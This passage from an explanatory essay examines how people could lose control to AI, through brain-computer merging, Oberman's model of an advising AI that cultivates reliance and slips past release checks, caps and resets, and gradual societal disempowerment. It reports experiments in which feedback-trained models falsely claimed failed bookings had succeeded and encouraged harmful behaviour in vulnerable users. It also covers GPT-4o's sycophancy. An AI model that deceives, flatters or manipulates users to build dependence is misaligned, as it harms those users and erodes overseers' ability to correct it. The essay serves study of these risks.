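- He always has it with him and rarely acts without consulting it.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He accepts what he finds there automatically.
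- He consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, which is why he wrote it down.

Clark and Chalmers are less sure that the last condition is necessary. Other philosophers, notably Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, reject the whole argument. They say a thing can be closely connected to someone's thinking without being part of it.

An AI that someone wears all day could easily satisfy the first two conditions. The third is more awkward because it requires accepting the AI's answers automatically, which Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender. The same habit that would make an assistant part of a person's mind also lets its mistakes through. The assistant usually fails the fourth condition. Otto wrote the entries in his notebook himself, but an assistant gives its user answers they have never seen before, and its maker can replace the underlying model overnight.

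Even if Clark and Chalmers are right, it doesn't follow that people would control an AI that had become part of them. Their thesis is about where a mind ends, and people can't control some of what is in their own heads, such as phobias and tunes that won't go away. If a stranger could rewrite Otto's notebook while he slept, the notebook would still be part of his memory by the first three conditions, and that would make him more vulnerable.

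### Who would steer the combination?

The stranger in this case would be the device's maker. Brain signals are noisy, and Merge Labs expects to need AI operating systems that infer the user's intent from limited data. The Paradromics implant already works somewhat like this. AI identifies the sounds the woman is trying to make, assembles them into words and builds whole sentences for a computer to speak. She can hear the result and object if it is wrong. But in Yang's experiment, most people who set out to cancel an arrangement sent a letter that suspended it instead, which suggests that people don't reliably object when software gets their intention slightly wrong. Objecting would be harder still with a device that fed suggestions into the brain, since the user might mistake a suggestion for her own idea.

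A company can gain a hold over implant users without bad intentions. Neuralink helped Arbaugh greatly when it changed its software to give him back his cursor, but the change also showed that he relies on the company's software to carry out his intentions. Among the harms reported in studies of implants, Tu lists the loss of functions that participants may have come to depend on. One Neuralink participant uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day, and he could hardly treat its maker as just another supplier. A company that sold both the implant and the assistant behind it would have a stronger hold, and Inc. Russia points out that success for Merge Labs could bring OpenAI more users.

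Speed is also a problem for the merging proposal. Suppose, for illustration, that a person can properly weigh 50 choices a day. If she merges with an AI and the combined system makes 1,000 choices a day, she can review 5 per cent of them. If a faster AI raises the total to 10,000, she can review 0.5 per cent. Suppose also that one choice in 100 is bad, that she picks which ones to review at random, and that she recognises every bad choice she reviews.

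| Choices the combined system makes in a day | Share she reviews (%) | Bad choices | Bad choices she catches, on average | Bad choices she misses, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 99.5 |

She weighs 50 choices a day, and if 1 per cent of choices are bad, she catches one bad choice every two days however fast the system gets. As the system speeds up, she misses more of them. An implant that let her weigh twice as many choices would raise her share of the 10,000 made each day from 0.5 to 1 per cent. To stay at 5 per cent, she would have to weigh 500 a day, ten times as many as she can now. The combined system keeps pace with a superintelligence, but she is the slow part of it, and faster communication with the machine would not change that because she is limited by the time she needs to think.

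The example is unfair to her in one respect, because she needn't choose at random. The AI could bring her the 50 choices that matter most, and she might then keep firm control of the system while seeing very little of it. This depends on alignment, because the AI must pick the right 50 and carry out her decisions faithfully. An AI that did both wouldn't need to be built into her, and building in one that did neither would make it no safer and might make it more dangerous.

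Musk and Altman could answer that later devices will speed up the thinking itself, by adding to the brain or replacing parts of it. In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider argues that nobody knows whether microchips can support consciousness. If they can't, replacing the parts of the brain responsible for it would diminish or end a person's experience. Even if they can, enough replacement might create somebody new instead of improving the person who agreed to it. On many theories of what makes someone the same person over time, a sufficiently drastic upgrade would kill that person, so merging with AI would not keep them in control.

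This objection applies to replacing the brain, which no present device does. Arbaugh's implant has restored abilities he had lost without taking over any of his thinking. People also change a great deal between 15 and 60 and survive, so a slow enough merge might be survivable too. Schneider argues that someone deciding whether to merge would be betting her life on an unsolved question in philosophy.

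*The Future of Human Evolution* (Nick Bostrom, 2004) imagines competing minds that run as software. They find it cheaper to hire specialised modules than to do their own arithmetic, and later hire others to put their thoughts into words or manage their affairs in line with their goals. A mind could still insist on making its own decisions, but it would be at a disadvantage against those that hired modules to make them. In the end, little may remain that we would recognise as a person, or even as conscious. Bostrom presents this as a possible result of unchecked competition, not a prediction, and his worry applies to biological brains as well as software.

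## Can an assistant that only gives advice end up making the decisions?

People who only read an AI's answers on a screen can ignore its recommendations, and some researchers have hoped that this would make even a very capable AI safe. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined the idea of an Oracle AI, which only answers questions, and found considerable difficulties even with a system this limited. An oracle can't move money or run machinery, so nothing happens until a person acts on an answer. One worry is that if people do whatever it recommends, it can act through them almost as if it could act directly.

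Oberman (2026) models this worry mathematically in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*. He argues that the freedom to ignore any single answer doesn't protect people over a long relationship, because the habit of following advice can grow from one answer to the next. In his example, a driver starts asking an assistant for directions. It is usually right, so she stops checking, and a year later she can't work out the route alone. Her goals haven't changed, and nobody has forced her to do anything.

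### How influence grows

Time in the model passes in rounds. In each round the adviser sends a message and the person acts. The adviser's influence, written ε (epsilon), is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. If ε is 0.3, she has a 30 per cent chance of doing what the message directs and a 70 per cent chance of doing what she would have done anyway. Influence then changes from one round to the next:

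ε(t+1) = (1 − δ)ε(t) + η(1 − ε(t))

- *t* is the number of the round.
- η (eta) is how strongly the message builds reliance. A plain answer might have an η of zero, and a flattering message that encourages the person to come back would have a higher one.
- 1 − ε(t) is the headroom, the share of behaviour that doesn't yet follow the advice.
- δ (delta) is the share of existing influence that fades each round.

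Suppose every message has an η of 0.1 and δ is 0.05. Starting from zero, influence reaches 0.10 after one round, 0.185 after two and about 0.54 after ten. It levels off at η/(η + δ), or two-thirds, where the amount each message adds (0.1 × 1/3) equals the amount lost to fading (0.05 × 2/3). If influence didn't fade, it would approach 1, and the person would eventually follow the advice almost every time.

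### What a person can still guarantee

Oberman measures a person's power by the best result she can secure whatever the adviser says. An analyst who values building her own forecasts, for instance, would build them all if left alone. The worst adviser for her would always recommend a ready-made forecast. With ε at 0.3, she would still build 70 per cent of her forecasts, so she can guarantee that share. In Oberman's simplest example, which has this form, the guarantee is always 1 − ε.

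More influence never improves the guarantee in more complicated cases either. An adviser with influence 0.5, for example, can copy anything an adviser with influence 0.3 does, by using its extra 0.2 to recommend what the person was going to do anyway. It can also use the extra 0.2 to push her toward a worse choice, so her worst case is at least as bad as with the weaker adviser.

This argument depends on what Oberman calls the echo condition. For anything the person could do, the adviser must have some message, or random mix of messages, that recommends it and leads to the same outcome. An adviser that can only say "take the bus" but is rewarded when the person walks doesn't meet the condition, and more influence would reduce its reward. A chatbot comes close to meeting it because it can write almost any text. The argument also assumes that when the person doesn't follow the advice, she acts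 as if she hadn't read it.

Under Oberman's strict standard, the analyst's guarantee falls as the adviser's influence rises, even if it always recommends exactly what she would have chosen. She loses nothing in practice, but she couldn't resist if it started recommending something else. He compares this to the republican idea of freedom, which he takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. On that view, a person is unfree if somebody else has the power to interfere with her arbitrarily, even if they never use it.

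Chin and colleagues would say the analyst is still in control as long as she has some reliable way to reach her goals, which a faithful adviser provides. Their definition seems better for judging how she is doing now. Oberman's is more useful when nobody knows whether the adviser is faithful or will stay that way. He also has an overall index of loss, which is lower when the adviser helps.

### When building reliance pays

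Oberman then asks what an adviser would do if its reward were the user's approval. The adviser can send either an answer, which is as helpful as possible and builds no reliance, or a cultivating message, which builds reliance but is slightly less useful and so earns *c* less approval in that round. A user who already defers to the adviser second-guesses it less and rates the same answer more highly. This adds αε to approval in every round, where α (alpha) is the extra approval that full influence would bring.

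The choice depends on the adviser's patience, γ (gamma), which is how much it values approval in the next round compared with approval now. At a γ of 0.95, approval 14 rounds away counts about half as much as approval now.

Oberman's main numerical example has α = 1, *c* = 0.1, η = 0.01 and δ = 0, so influence never fades. One cultivating message at the start lowers approval by 0.1 in that round, but it also raises influence by 0.01, which adds 0.01 of approval in every later round. The discounted gains total 0.01 × γ/(1 − γ). They exceed the initial loss only if γ/(1 − γ) is more than 10, which requires γ above 10/11, or about 0.909, so a less patient adviser always answers.

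A more patient adviser cultivates influence for a while and then stops, because each message adds less when there is less influence left to gain. At a γ of 0.95, another cultivating message is worth 0.19 × (1 − ε), which falls to the cost of 0.1 when influence, ε, reaches about 0.47. Influence after *k* cultivating messages is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, so reaching that level from zero takes 64 rounds. At a γ of 0.99, the adviser cultivates for 229 rounds and stops when influence is near 0.90. After that, it gives only helpful answers, and the person follows about nine-tenths of them.

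Oberman also considers what happens if influence goes back to zero at the end of every session. With a γ of 0.95 and a session of 15 rounds, an adviser that sends a cultivating message in the first round gives up 0.1 and gains 0.01 in each of the 14 remaining rounds. After discounting, those gains total 0.0973, a net loss of 0.0027. With a 16th round they total 0.1020, a net gain of 0.0020. A later message has fewer rounds in which to make up the 0.1, so if cultivating isn't worthwhile in the first round, it isn't worthwhile in any other. Under the best policy, the adviser therefore cultivates in 16-round sessions but never in 15-round ones.

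The switch is sharp, but little changes at first. In a 16-round session the best policy cultivates exactly once and raises influence to 1 per cent. Applying the same arithmetic to longer sessions shows how slowly the effect builds up:

| Rounds in a session | Cultivating messages | Highest influence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 12 | 11 |
| 100 | 54 | 42 |
| No limit | 64 | 47 |

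### A check, a cap and a reset

Before releasing an adviser, a developer could check that people hardly follow its advice. In Oberman's model, this check limits the adviser's influence only on the day of release. If the adviser is patient enough and influence doesn't fade, it then raises its influence to the levels calculated above. Testing every message doesn't help either, because no message can shift someone's behaviour by more than the adviser's existing influence, and so every message passes a test that allows shifts of that size. A stricter test would still miss messages that build reliance while recommending what the person had already planned, such as "You're right, take the ring road."

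Oberman proves that for any starting level of influence below 1 and any loss short of total, a patient enough adviser will eventually cause a bigger loss. He does not claim that the loss is large in every deployment. A check before release could also be useful if it measured the users rather than the AI. People who have spent years with a weak assistant may give its much stronger successor a lot of influence on the first day, and a test of the new system alone wouldn't reveal this.

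A cap keeps influence below a fixed level whatever happens in the conversations. In the forecasting example, a cap of 0.1 would let the analyst guarantee 90 per cent of her forecasts. The general guarantee is much weaker because small pushes can accumulate. If the most value a person could get in total is 1/(1 − γ), Oberman's bound on the loss is the cap divided by (1 − γ)². At a γ of 0.95, the total is 20 and the bound is 400 times the cap. A cap of 0.01 therefore limits the loss to a fifth of the total, but at a cap of 0.05 the bound equals the total. The adviser also still has a reason to build reliance up to the cap.

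The cap limits how much a person can lose from her current position, but it doesn't undo earlier losses. Suppose an adviser recommends in every round that a city sell its reservoir, which it could never buy back. If the city follows the advice with a 5 per cent chance each round, the adviser's influence never exceeds 5 per cent, but the chance that the city still owns the reservoir after 50 rounds is only 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent.

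A reset returns the adviser's influence to a starting level at regular intervals. If sessions are short enough and influence restarts at zero, the adviser no longer has a reason to build reliance, as in the 15-round case. But the reset doesn't limit how much influence the adviser can gain within a session if it builds reliance anyway. Messages with an η of 0.1 could raise influence from zero to 0.77 by the last round of a 15-round session.

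I would be more worried about whether a reset works at all, since the habit belongs to the person.

Clearing an assistant's memory doesn't erase the trust its user has built up. An analyst who has approved the assistant's drafts for five years will probably approve the next one too, even if the assistant no longer has any record of her. Oberman allows for users who begin a session with some trust, but his 15-round result holds only if they begin with none.

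None of these safeguards undoes decisions that people have already taken on the adviser's recommendation, or brings back skills they have lost.

### How realistic is the model?

Oberman chose his numbers to illustrate the model, not to describe any real assistant, and the results are sensitive to them. In the main example, influence never fades. With fading, the level of patience at which cultivation becomes worthwhile is *c*/(αη + *c*(1 − δ)). If 5 per cent of influence faded each round (δ = 0.05), this threshold would rise from 0.909 to 0.952, so the adviser with a γ of 0.95 would never cultivate. An adviser with a γ of 0.99 would stop cultivating if about 9 per cent faded each round.

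In the model, how much users rely on the assistant depends on how engaging its messages are, not on how good its advice is. Real people often use an algorithm less after seeing it fail. Oberman deliberately leaves this out because he wants guarantees that hold regardless of the advice's quality, but the omission makes the model a poor predictor of what ordinary users will do.

The assumption that reliant users give more approval may also be wrong. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, reliance and ratings of helpfulness moved in opposite directions. If reliance adds nothing to approval (α = 0), the adviser has no reason to cultivate reliance. It would have a reason again if its company rewarded it for being used rather than for being liked, since people who rely on an assistant tend to use it more.

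A single number for influence also doesn't show which decisions are being influenced. A man who follows every driving direction but ignores all advice about his marriage might have the same ε as one who does the opposite, and most people would worry more about the second man.

People also use advice to make their own plans. A driver who hears "leave the motorway here" may guess that there is traffic ahead and take a different exit she prefers. Oberman's model excludes this, because in it she either obeys or does what she would have done anyway. He shows that someone who can use advice this way can guarantee at least as much as the model implies, so the model may overstate her loss. Nobody has proved that what she can guarantee always falls as influence rises, but at an ε of 1 she never acts on her own plans and so has no more power than anyone else.

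Other omissions make the model too optimistic. It compares the analyst with what she could do alone on the first day, so it leaves out any forecasting skill she loses over years of accepting ready-made forecasts. It also assumes that what she wants stays the same, although an adviser might change it. The model is good evidence that an adviser isn't safe just because she can always ignore it, but it provides little evidence of how much influence real assistants will gain.

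### Can this happen without a plan?

The adviser in the model finds the best policy over hundreds of rounds, which seems a lot to expect of a sub-human assistant. But an assistant doesn't need to plan if its training reinforces whatever earns approval. A dog that gets scraps when it whines at the table learns to whine without working out why its owner gives in.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked it to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage users from taking the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In another setting, it learned to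 encourage drug use and other harmful behaviour in users whose descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while still giving other users proper advice. It learned to pick out the vulnerable users even when they were only 2 per cent of the total.

These conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so the model had no chance to build up a habit. The setting closest to Oberman's involved users who were unsure whether to do something harmful. Those who did it had a good experience and rated the model's later messages more highly, and the model learned to leave out the risks. As in Oberman's model, a message changed the user first and won approval later. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting is unrealistic. Their users were also language models with obvious weaknesses, so the experiment shows what training on approval can produce, but not how often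 it does so with real people.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it had become obsequious. An AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its users too much is called sycophancy. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*. OpenAI thought several changes had contributed, together weakening its primary reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025). Some testers had found the model slightly "off", but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that good results from trials with users persuaded OpenAI to release it anyway. OpenAI withdrew the update after the complaints, which show that users can notice flattery and object to it, at least when it is this blatant.

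Training on approval doesn't always have a strong effect of this kind. The preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested hardly changed the rate of disempowering replies.

There is better evidence on how people respond to sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51 per cent of the time on average. Because every post had the same verdict, any mistake by a fair judge would have favoured the writer, but a fair judge probably would not have sided with half of them.

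In one experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a critical chatbot for eight rounds. Those with the sycophantic chatbot rated its responses 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it 8 to 9 per cent more, and rated themselves 13 per cent more likely to use it again for similar questions. They were also more certain that they had been right, and less willing to apologise or make amends. People described the two chatbots as objective or fair about equally often. In the version of the work published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 participants, in which even a single interaction with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship.

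These experiments measured whether people intended to come back, not whether they did. They also didn't test whether people would follow a sycophantic AI against their own inclinations, since it mostly supported what they had already done. In Oberman's terms, such supportive messages could build influence without using it. The influence would matter only when the AI recommended something its users didn't already want.

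If people immediately prefer sycophantic answers, one of Oberman's main assumptions may be wrong. In his model, building reliance loses the adviser some approval at first, so only a patient adviser does it, and short sessions remove the incentive. If flattery wins more approval now and also brings people back, even an adviser with no patience would build reliance, and 15-round sessions would not prevent it. A weak assistant trained only on immediate ratings could do this without planning.

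Cheng and colleagues' results don't quite establish this. The researchers instructed the critical chatbot to treat users' actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so participants may just have preferred flattery to a scolding. A tactful adviser who sometimes disagreed might have earned more approval than either chatbot.

Companies can also select for long-term effects that a weak assistant does not plan for. When OpenAI tests a new model on a small number of users, it looks at usage patterns as well as ratings. If a company kept whichever version people were using most a month later, it could end up choosing the one that built the most reliance, even if neither the assistant nor anyone at the company had intended that.

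After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help if people can say, when asked later, that they regret following the advice. But in Oberman's model, a longer view is what makes building reliance worthwhile. If the company judges long-term satisfaction mainly by whether people keep coming back, the change could make the problem worse.

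## How could individual dependence become a loss of control for a whole society?

A city whose analysts follow an adviser too readily may still control its budget. Councillors, auditors, journalists or voters can notice that something is wrong and have the analysts or the adviser replaced. A whole society loses control through dependence only if these ways of correcting mistakes weaken too.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines people as permanently disempowered only if they lose both practical influence over the goals that matter and every realistic means of ever regaining it. By this standard, heavy dependence on AI is not enough to disempower a society, though a society could be disempowered even while its people were numerous and well off.

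### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), who introduced the idea of gradual disempowerment, argue that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people can influence them explicitly, such as by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also need people. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a culture needs people to make songs and pass on customs. A government that treats its people badly enough risks losing their work and taxes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions have stayed in line with human interests "only because of the necessity of human participation".

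If AI can do the work better or more cheaply, that need goes away, even if no AI ever seeks power.

The explicit levers then weaken as well. Most people get their spending money from wages, so if wages fall, their purchases have less influence on what companies make. People can still vote, but an election result has an effect only if somebody carries it out. Fisher points out in *liberty by design* that employees sometimes refuse illegal tasks or report them to the public, and that most soldiers would refuse a direct order to fire on civilians. A fully automated institution has no employees or soldiers who could refuse.

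The risk to society depends largely on whether AI will remove the need for human work. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) identifies three premises behind the alarm about jobs: AI will be able to do the vast majority of tasks in most white-collar professions within about a decade, employers will adopt it quickly and lay people off, and new jobs will not make up for the old ones. In the past, new jobs have replaced those lost to machines. But *no humans need apply* argues that earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people able to do many others, so weavers' children could become clerks. AI might be able to do the clerk's job as well. If any of the three premises fails, people keep much of their bargaining power, even if they are attached to their AI assistants.

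### A state that needs fewer people

A hypothetical country shows how the process could reinforce itself. At first, its government collects 100 crowns, 70 from taxes on wages and 30 from taxes on companies. AI then takes over half the paid work. Wage taxes fall to 35 crowns, but companies become more profitable and pay 85. The government now has 120 crowns to spend, so ministers welcome the change. Workers' share of its revenue has fallen from 70 per cent to 29 per cent (35/120).

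A general strike used to threaten most of the government's income, but now it would lose more if a few companies moved their data centres abroad. This gives it more reason to avoid upsetting those companies than to avoid upsetting workers. It also has less reason to pay for universities, because skilled workers no longer bring in as much tax. If it cuts university funding, fewer young people learn to do the work that AI can't yet do. Employers then use AI for some of that work too, and wage tax revenue falls further.

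Suppose a tax office replaces its 2,000 inspectors with an AI system and 40 supervisors. The system makes fewer mistakes than the inspectors did. But a minister who wanted to ruin opposition politicians with repeated audits would once have needed dozens of inspectors to cooperate, and one of them would probably have told a newspaper. Now he needs only the few people who give the system its instructions.

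Citizens can still vote the government out, but the new ministers would inherit the same revenue and the same tax office, and they might need the companies' AI to work out how to tax the companies more heavily. Voters would judge their efforts partly by asking assistants made by those companies. A change in the economy therefore weakens people's control over the state, and a change in how they learn about politics makes it harder for them to respond. Kulveit and colleagues think failures could spread from one system to another in this way until nobody can reverse them.

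Countries that depend on oil revenue are an imperfect precedent. Some political scientists think these countries' governments answer less to citizens because they need less tax from them. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. The invented country could also have stopped the process early by protecting its universities and keeping more inspectors while workers still supplied most of the revenue. But its voters had no obvious reason to demand this, because public services were improving.

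### Comfort, competition and complexity

People may hand decisions to AI because it is easier and more pleasant than making them. If this were the only thing pushing a society towards AI, even millions of dependent people could stop when they disliked the results, provided they had kept the skills to decide for themselves. They would lose some convenience, but they wouldn't fall behind competitors who kept using AI.

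Competition is harder to escape because it affects even people who dislike AI. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra uses the term "obsolescence regime" for a world in which anyone who refuses to rely on AI can't keep up with those who do. In *What we're doing here*, she describes her blog as an attempt to think ahead to a future in which AI makes all the most important decisions. Competition could bring about that future even if hardly anyone wanted it. Sharma and colleagues, who studied disempowerment in individual conversations, expect people to compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against AI agents alone, so this pressure could begin long before any AI could replace people.

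*The AI Layoff Trap*, an economics paper whose abstract is quoted in Unpopular Front's *marx keynes and ai*, models how competition could lead companies to automate more than is good for them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten equal companies sell to the same public. Each can save $10 million a year by replacing workers with AI, but those workers then spend $15 million less, a loss spread equally across all ten companies. A company that automates saves $10 million and loses only $1.5 million in sales from its own layoffs. If all ten automate, each saves $10 million and loses $15 million. Every manager could foresee this and still automate, because a company that held back would lose $13.5 million to the other nine companies' layoffs and save nothing. The model assumes that AI displaces workers faster than the economy can find them new work, but it doesn't require anyone to trust AI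 or enjoy using it.

Armies face a harsher version of this. Paul Scharre led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons. In an interview with Rodriguez, he describes a possible "battlefield singularity", in which war becomes too fast and complex for humans to keep up. Even militaries that would rather keep people in decisions may fear losing to an enemy that has removed them. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, worried about competitors whose machines made bad decisions but made them faster. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also warns that human control might decline too subtly for anyone to notice before people have ceded their authority.

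Complexity is a third reason people might be unable to take decisions back. The AI researcher Paul Christiano describes how this could happen in *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure over short periods. Someone can test a thousand ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice and keep those that work. It's much harder to test whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expects society to get better at reaching measurable goals than at reaching the ones people care about.

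A police force, for example, could use AI to reduce reported crime. At first the AI might suggest better patrols. But discouraging people from reporting burglaries also reduces the figure, and a powerful enough search could find subtler methods that the police chief doesn't recognise as cheating. Christiano expects people to notice such problems for a while and fix them with better measures. Eventually, he expects, the system will become too complex for people to fix by reasoning about it, so they will need AI to fix it and will have to judge that AI's success by something they can measure.

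Christiano thinks people may never agree that anything has gone wrong, since many of them really will be getting richer. Populist movements may demand reform without knowing what to change. In a later AXRP interview (2021), he said people might be unable to undo the delegation even if they wanted to, because they would have no alternative to the AI systems doing the work and those systems could stop them.

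Christiano's scenario assumes that nobody solves the problem of making AI systems try to do what people want. It also assumes fairly broad deployment, which becomes less likely if AI advances very fast. The scenario therefore belongs to the same middle range of futures as the six-link argument.

Of competition, complexity and comfort, only comfort requires individuals to depend on AI. The managers in the layoff example could all distrust AI and still face competitive pressure, and a police chief with excellent judgment might still be unable to check a million small changes to how her force works. Individual dependence can make competition and complexity worse, but ending cognitive surrender would not remove them. Kulveit and colleagues' argument could therefore hold even if most of the evidence about individual habits turned out to be weak. In that case, people's habit of relying on weaker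 assistants would have contributed much less to the loss of control.

### Do people already prefer AI to politicians?

Survey evidence suggests that people might welcome AI government. The Collective Intelligence Project surveyed more than 6,000 people in 70 countries over seven rounds for its *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, and reports that 58 per cent trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Only family doctors and public research institutions ranked above chatbots.

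*More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* describes the result as 30 per cent more people trusting their chatbot than trusting their representative. That compares two totals, so if 50 people in 100 trust their chatbot and 20 trust their representative, we still don't know how many of the 100 trust the chatbot more.

A more direct question produced a lower figure, with 38 per cent of about 1,058 people surveyed trusting AI to make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives, according to the Collective Intelligence Project. The project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* attributes this opinion to "the global public", although most people didn't share it. Agreement rose slightly in each of three rounds between March and August 2025. Those who agreed may have been expressing a low opinion of politicians, and someone who thinks a chatbot would do better than her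 senator may still want to be able to vote it out.

Americans have become warier. In June 2026, The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) found that 57 per cent of voters had little or no trust in AI to provide accurate and unbiased information. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) reports that trust in AI is declining even as people use it more, and AP-NORC (2026) found continued scepticism in September. The questions and respondents differed from those in the global survey, so these polls don't contradict it, but they make it doubtful that trust always grows with use. In the global survey, 75 per cent of employees said their employers expected them to use AI at least weekly, and 55 per cent of people thought AI would make good jobs harder to find. Many people apparently use AI because their work requires it, so competition seems to drive their use more than comfort does.

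A few national leaders have openly turned to AI. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he quite often asked chatbots for a second opinion. That is mild reliance, and may even improve a decision. The next month Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister and responsibility for public procurement. This was closer to deference, since Rama wanted Diella eventually to decide who won public contracts, but the title doesn't show how many decisions it really makes. Two cases are too few to judge how common deference is among officials.

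Anthropic and the United States government disagreed over who sets the limits on a government's AI. Anthropic would not let the government use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons beyond human control. On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration designated the company a threat to the supply chain and barred it from government contracts, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026). A month later a federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, as LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* reports.

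In this case, a company's staff refused a use of AI, much as Fisher's soldiers might refuse an order, and a court then restrained the government. Both checks relied on people. The administration's willingness to ban the company also suggests that it didn't feel dependent on any single supplier. That is somewhat reassuring, but a government that can replace one company's AI with another's might still be unable to do without AI.

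### People already own software that is better than they are

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* gives a short version of the worry. AI becomes much better than people at making decisions, so people hand most of them over, and it uses manipulation to take over other decisions. People then lose control of the future, which turns out badly by their values.

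AI Impacts also records the strong objection that people don't generally seem to become disempowered by owning software far superior to them. A route planner compares more roads in a second than a driver could in a week, but the driver still chooses where to go. Although the software makes thousands of small decisions, she has more control over her journey than she had with a paper map.

This objection shows that people don't lose control of a system merely because it is better than them at a task. It is less reassuring about systems that help people choose their goals. A council can't easily tell whether its AI has chosen the best flood defences for the next 50 years, whereas a driver can easily tell whether she has reached her sister's house. Existing software is also used while its owners' labour is still needed, so we can't learn from its record what happens when that need ends.

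The last step of the argument can also be disputed, because a future that people don't control might still be good for them. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that people could plan for such a future, but thinks a good outcome would be very hard to arrange, and especially unlikely if people lost control by accident. People who keep control can at least correct their mistakes, including mistakes about what is good for them.

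### Slow adoption and public resistance

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products with them, and getting people to adopt those products, and they think different factors limit the speed of each. Factories had electric power for nearly 40 years before it raised productivity much, because owners first had to redesign buildings and reorganise work around it.

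They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. They reviewed about 50 uses of prediction to make decisions about individuals, including predictions of crime and child maltreatment, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. More complex systems can fail in ways that testing misses. The health-software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect an infection.

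Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to keep control, and a growing share of jobs to consist of controlling AI. They think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. They don't claim to know what will happen after the period they describe.

Their evidence on speed is partly out of date. They cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. By 2025 most employees in the global survey said their employers expected them to use it every week, though that doesn't show how many hours they used it.

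Slow adoption also doesn't refute gradual disempowerment, which is itself slow. Forty years would give a country time to write good laws and train supervisors, but also time for everyone who remembers the old methods to retire. Jobs controlling AI keep people in control only if they can still spot its errors, and the experienced radiologists who accepted wrong AI suggestions had such a job.

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that theories of gradual disempowerment leave out people's reactions. He says Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but not feedback that slows it down, so in their account society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He finds this implausible because people act on what they expect to happen. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly,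 workers who expect AI to make them powerless might strike or elect a government that bans it, long before they lose any power. He calls a social upheaval caused by the expectation of transformative AI a social singularity.

Real societies have corrected course. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that after automated trading apparently contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply. But a crash is sudden and easy to see, whereas the voters in the invented country saw only better services. In a conflict, an angry public might force its government to restrain AI, but a government afraid of its neighbours or its own public might adopt more of it. Jedlička's objection gives reason to doubt a smooth decline, but little reason to think that people would be in control after the upheaval.

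### Ownership, law and honest assistants

People might keep control without working, as shareholders and retired people do now. If they own the companies and the law protects their property, their income could grow even as their wages disappear. Suppose the economy's total income grows from 100 units to 1,000 while people's share falls from 60 to 10 per cent. Their income would rise from 60 units to 100, but they would command only a tenth of the economy's resources instead of most of them, and would have much less say over how the economy develops.

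Owning something also doesn't guarantee control over it. Cotra, whom AI Impacts quotes, compares humans with an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can't tell from interviews which applicants have his interests at heart. Christiano imagines investors who try to use their profits to change the world, while their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

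Courts can protect real children who inherit fortunes by appointing guardians and punishing those who steal. This protection relies on judges who are adults and understand what a guardian has done, but in Cotra's comparison all humans are in the child's position. Courts might still protect people if AI systems enforced the law faithfully, which depends on alignment. The protection also depends on the law staying the same, and people who contribute little to the economy may find it harder to stop others from changing it.

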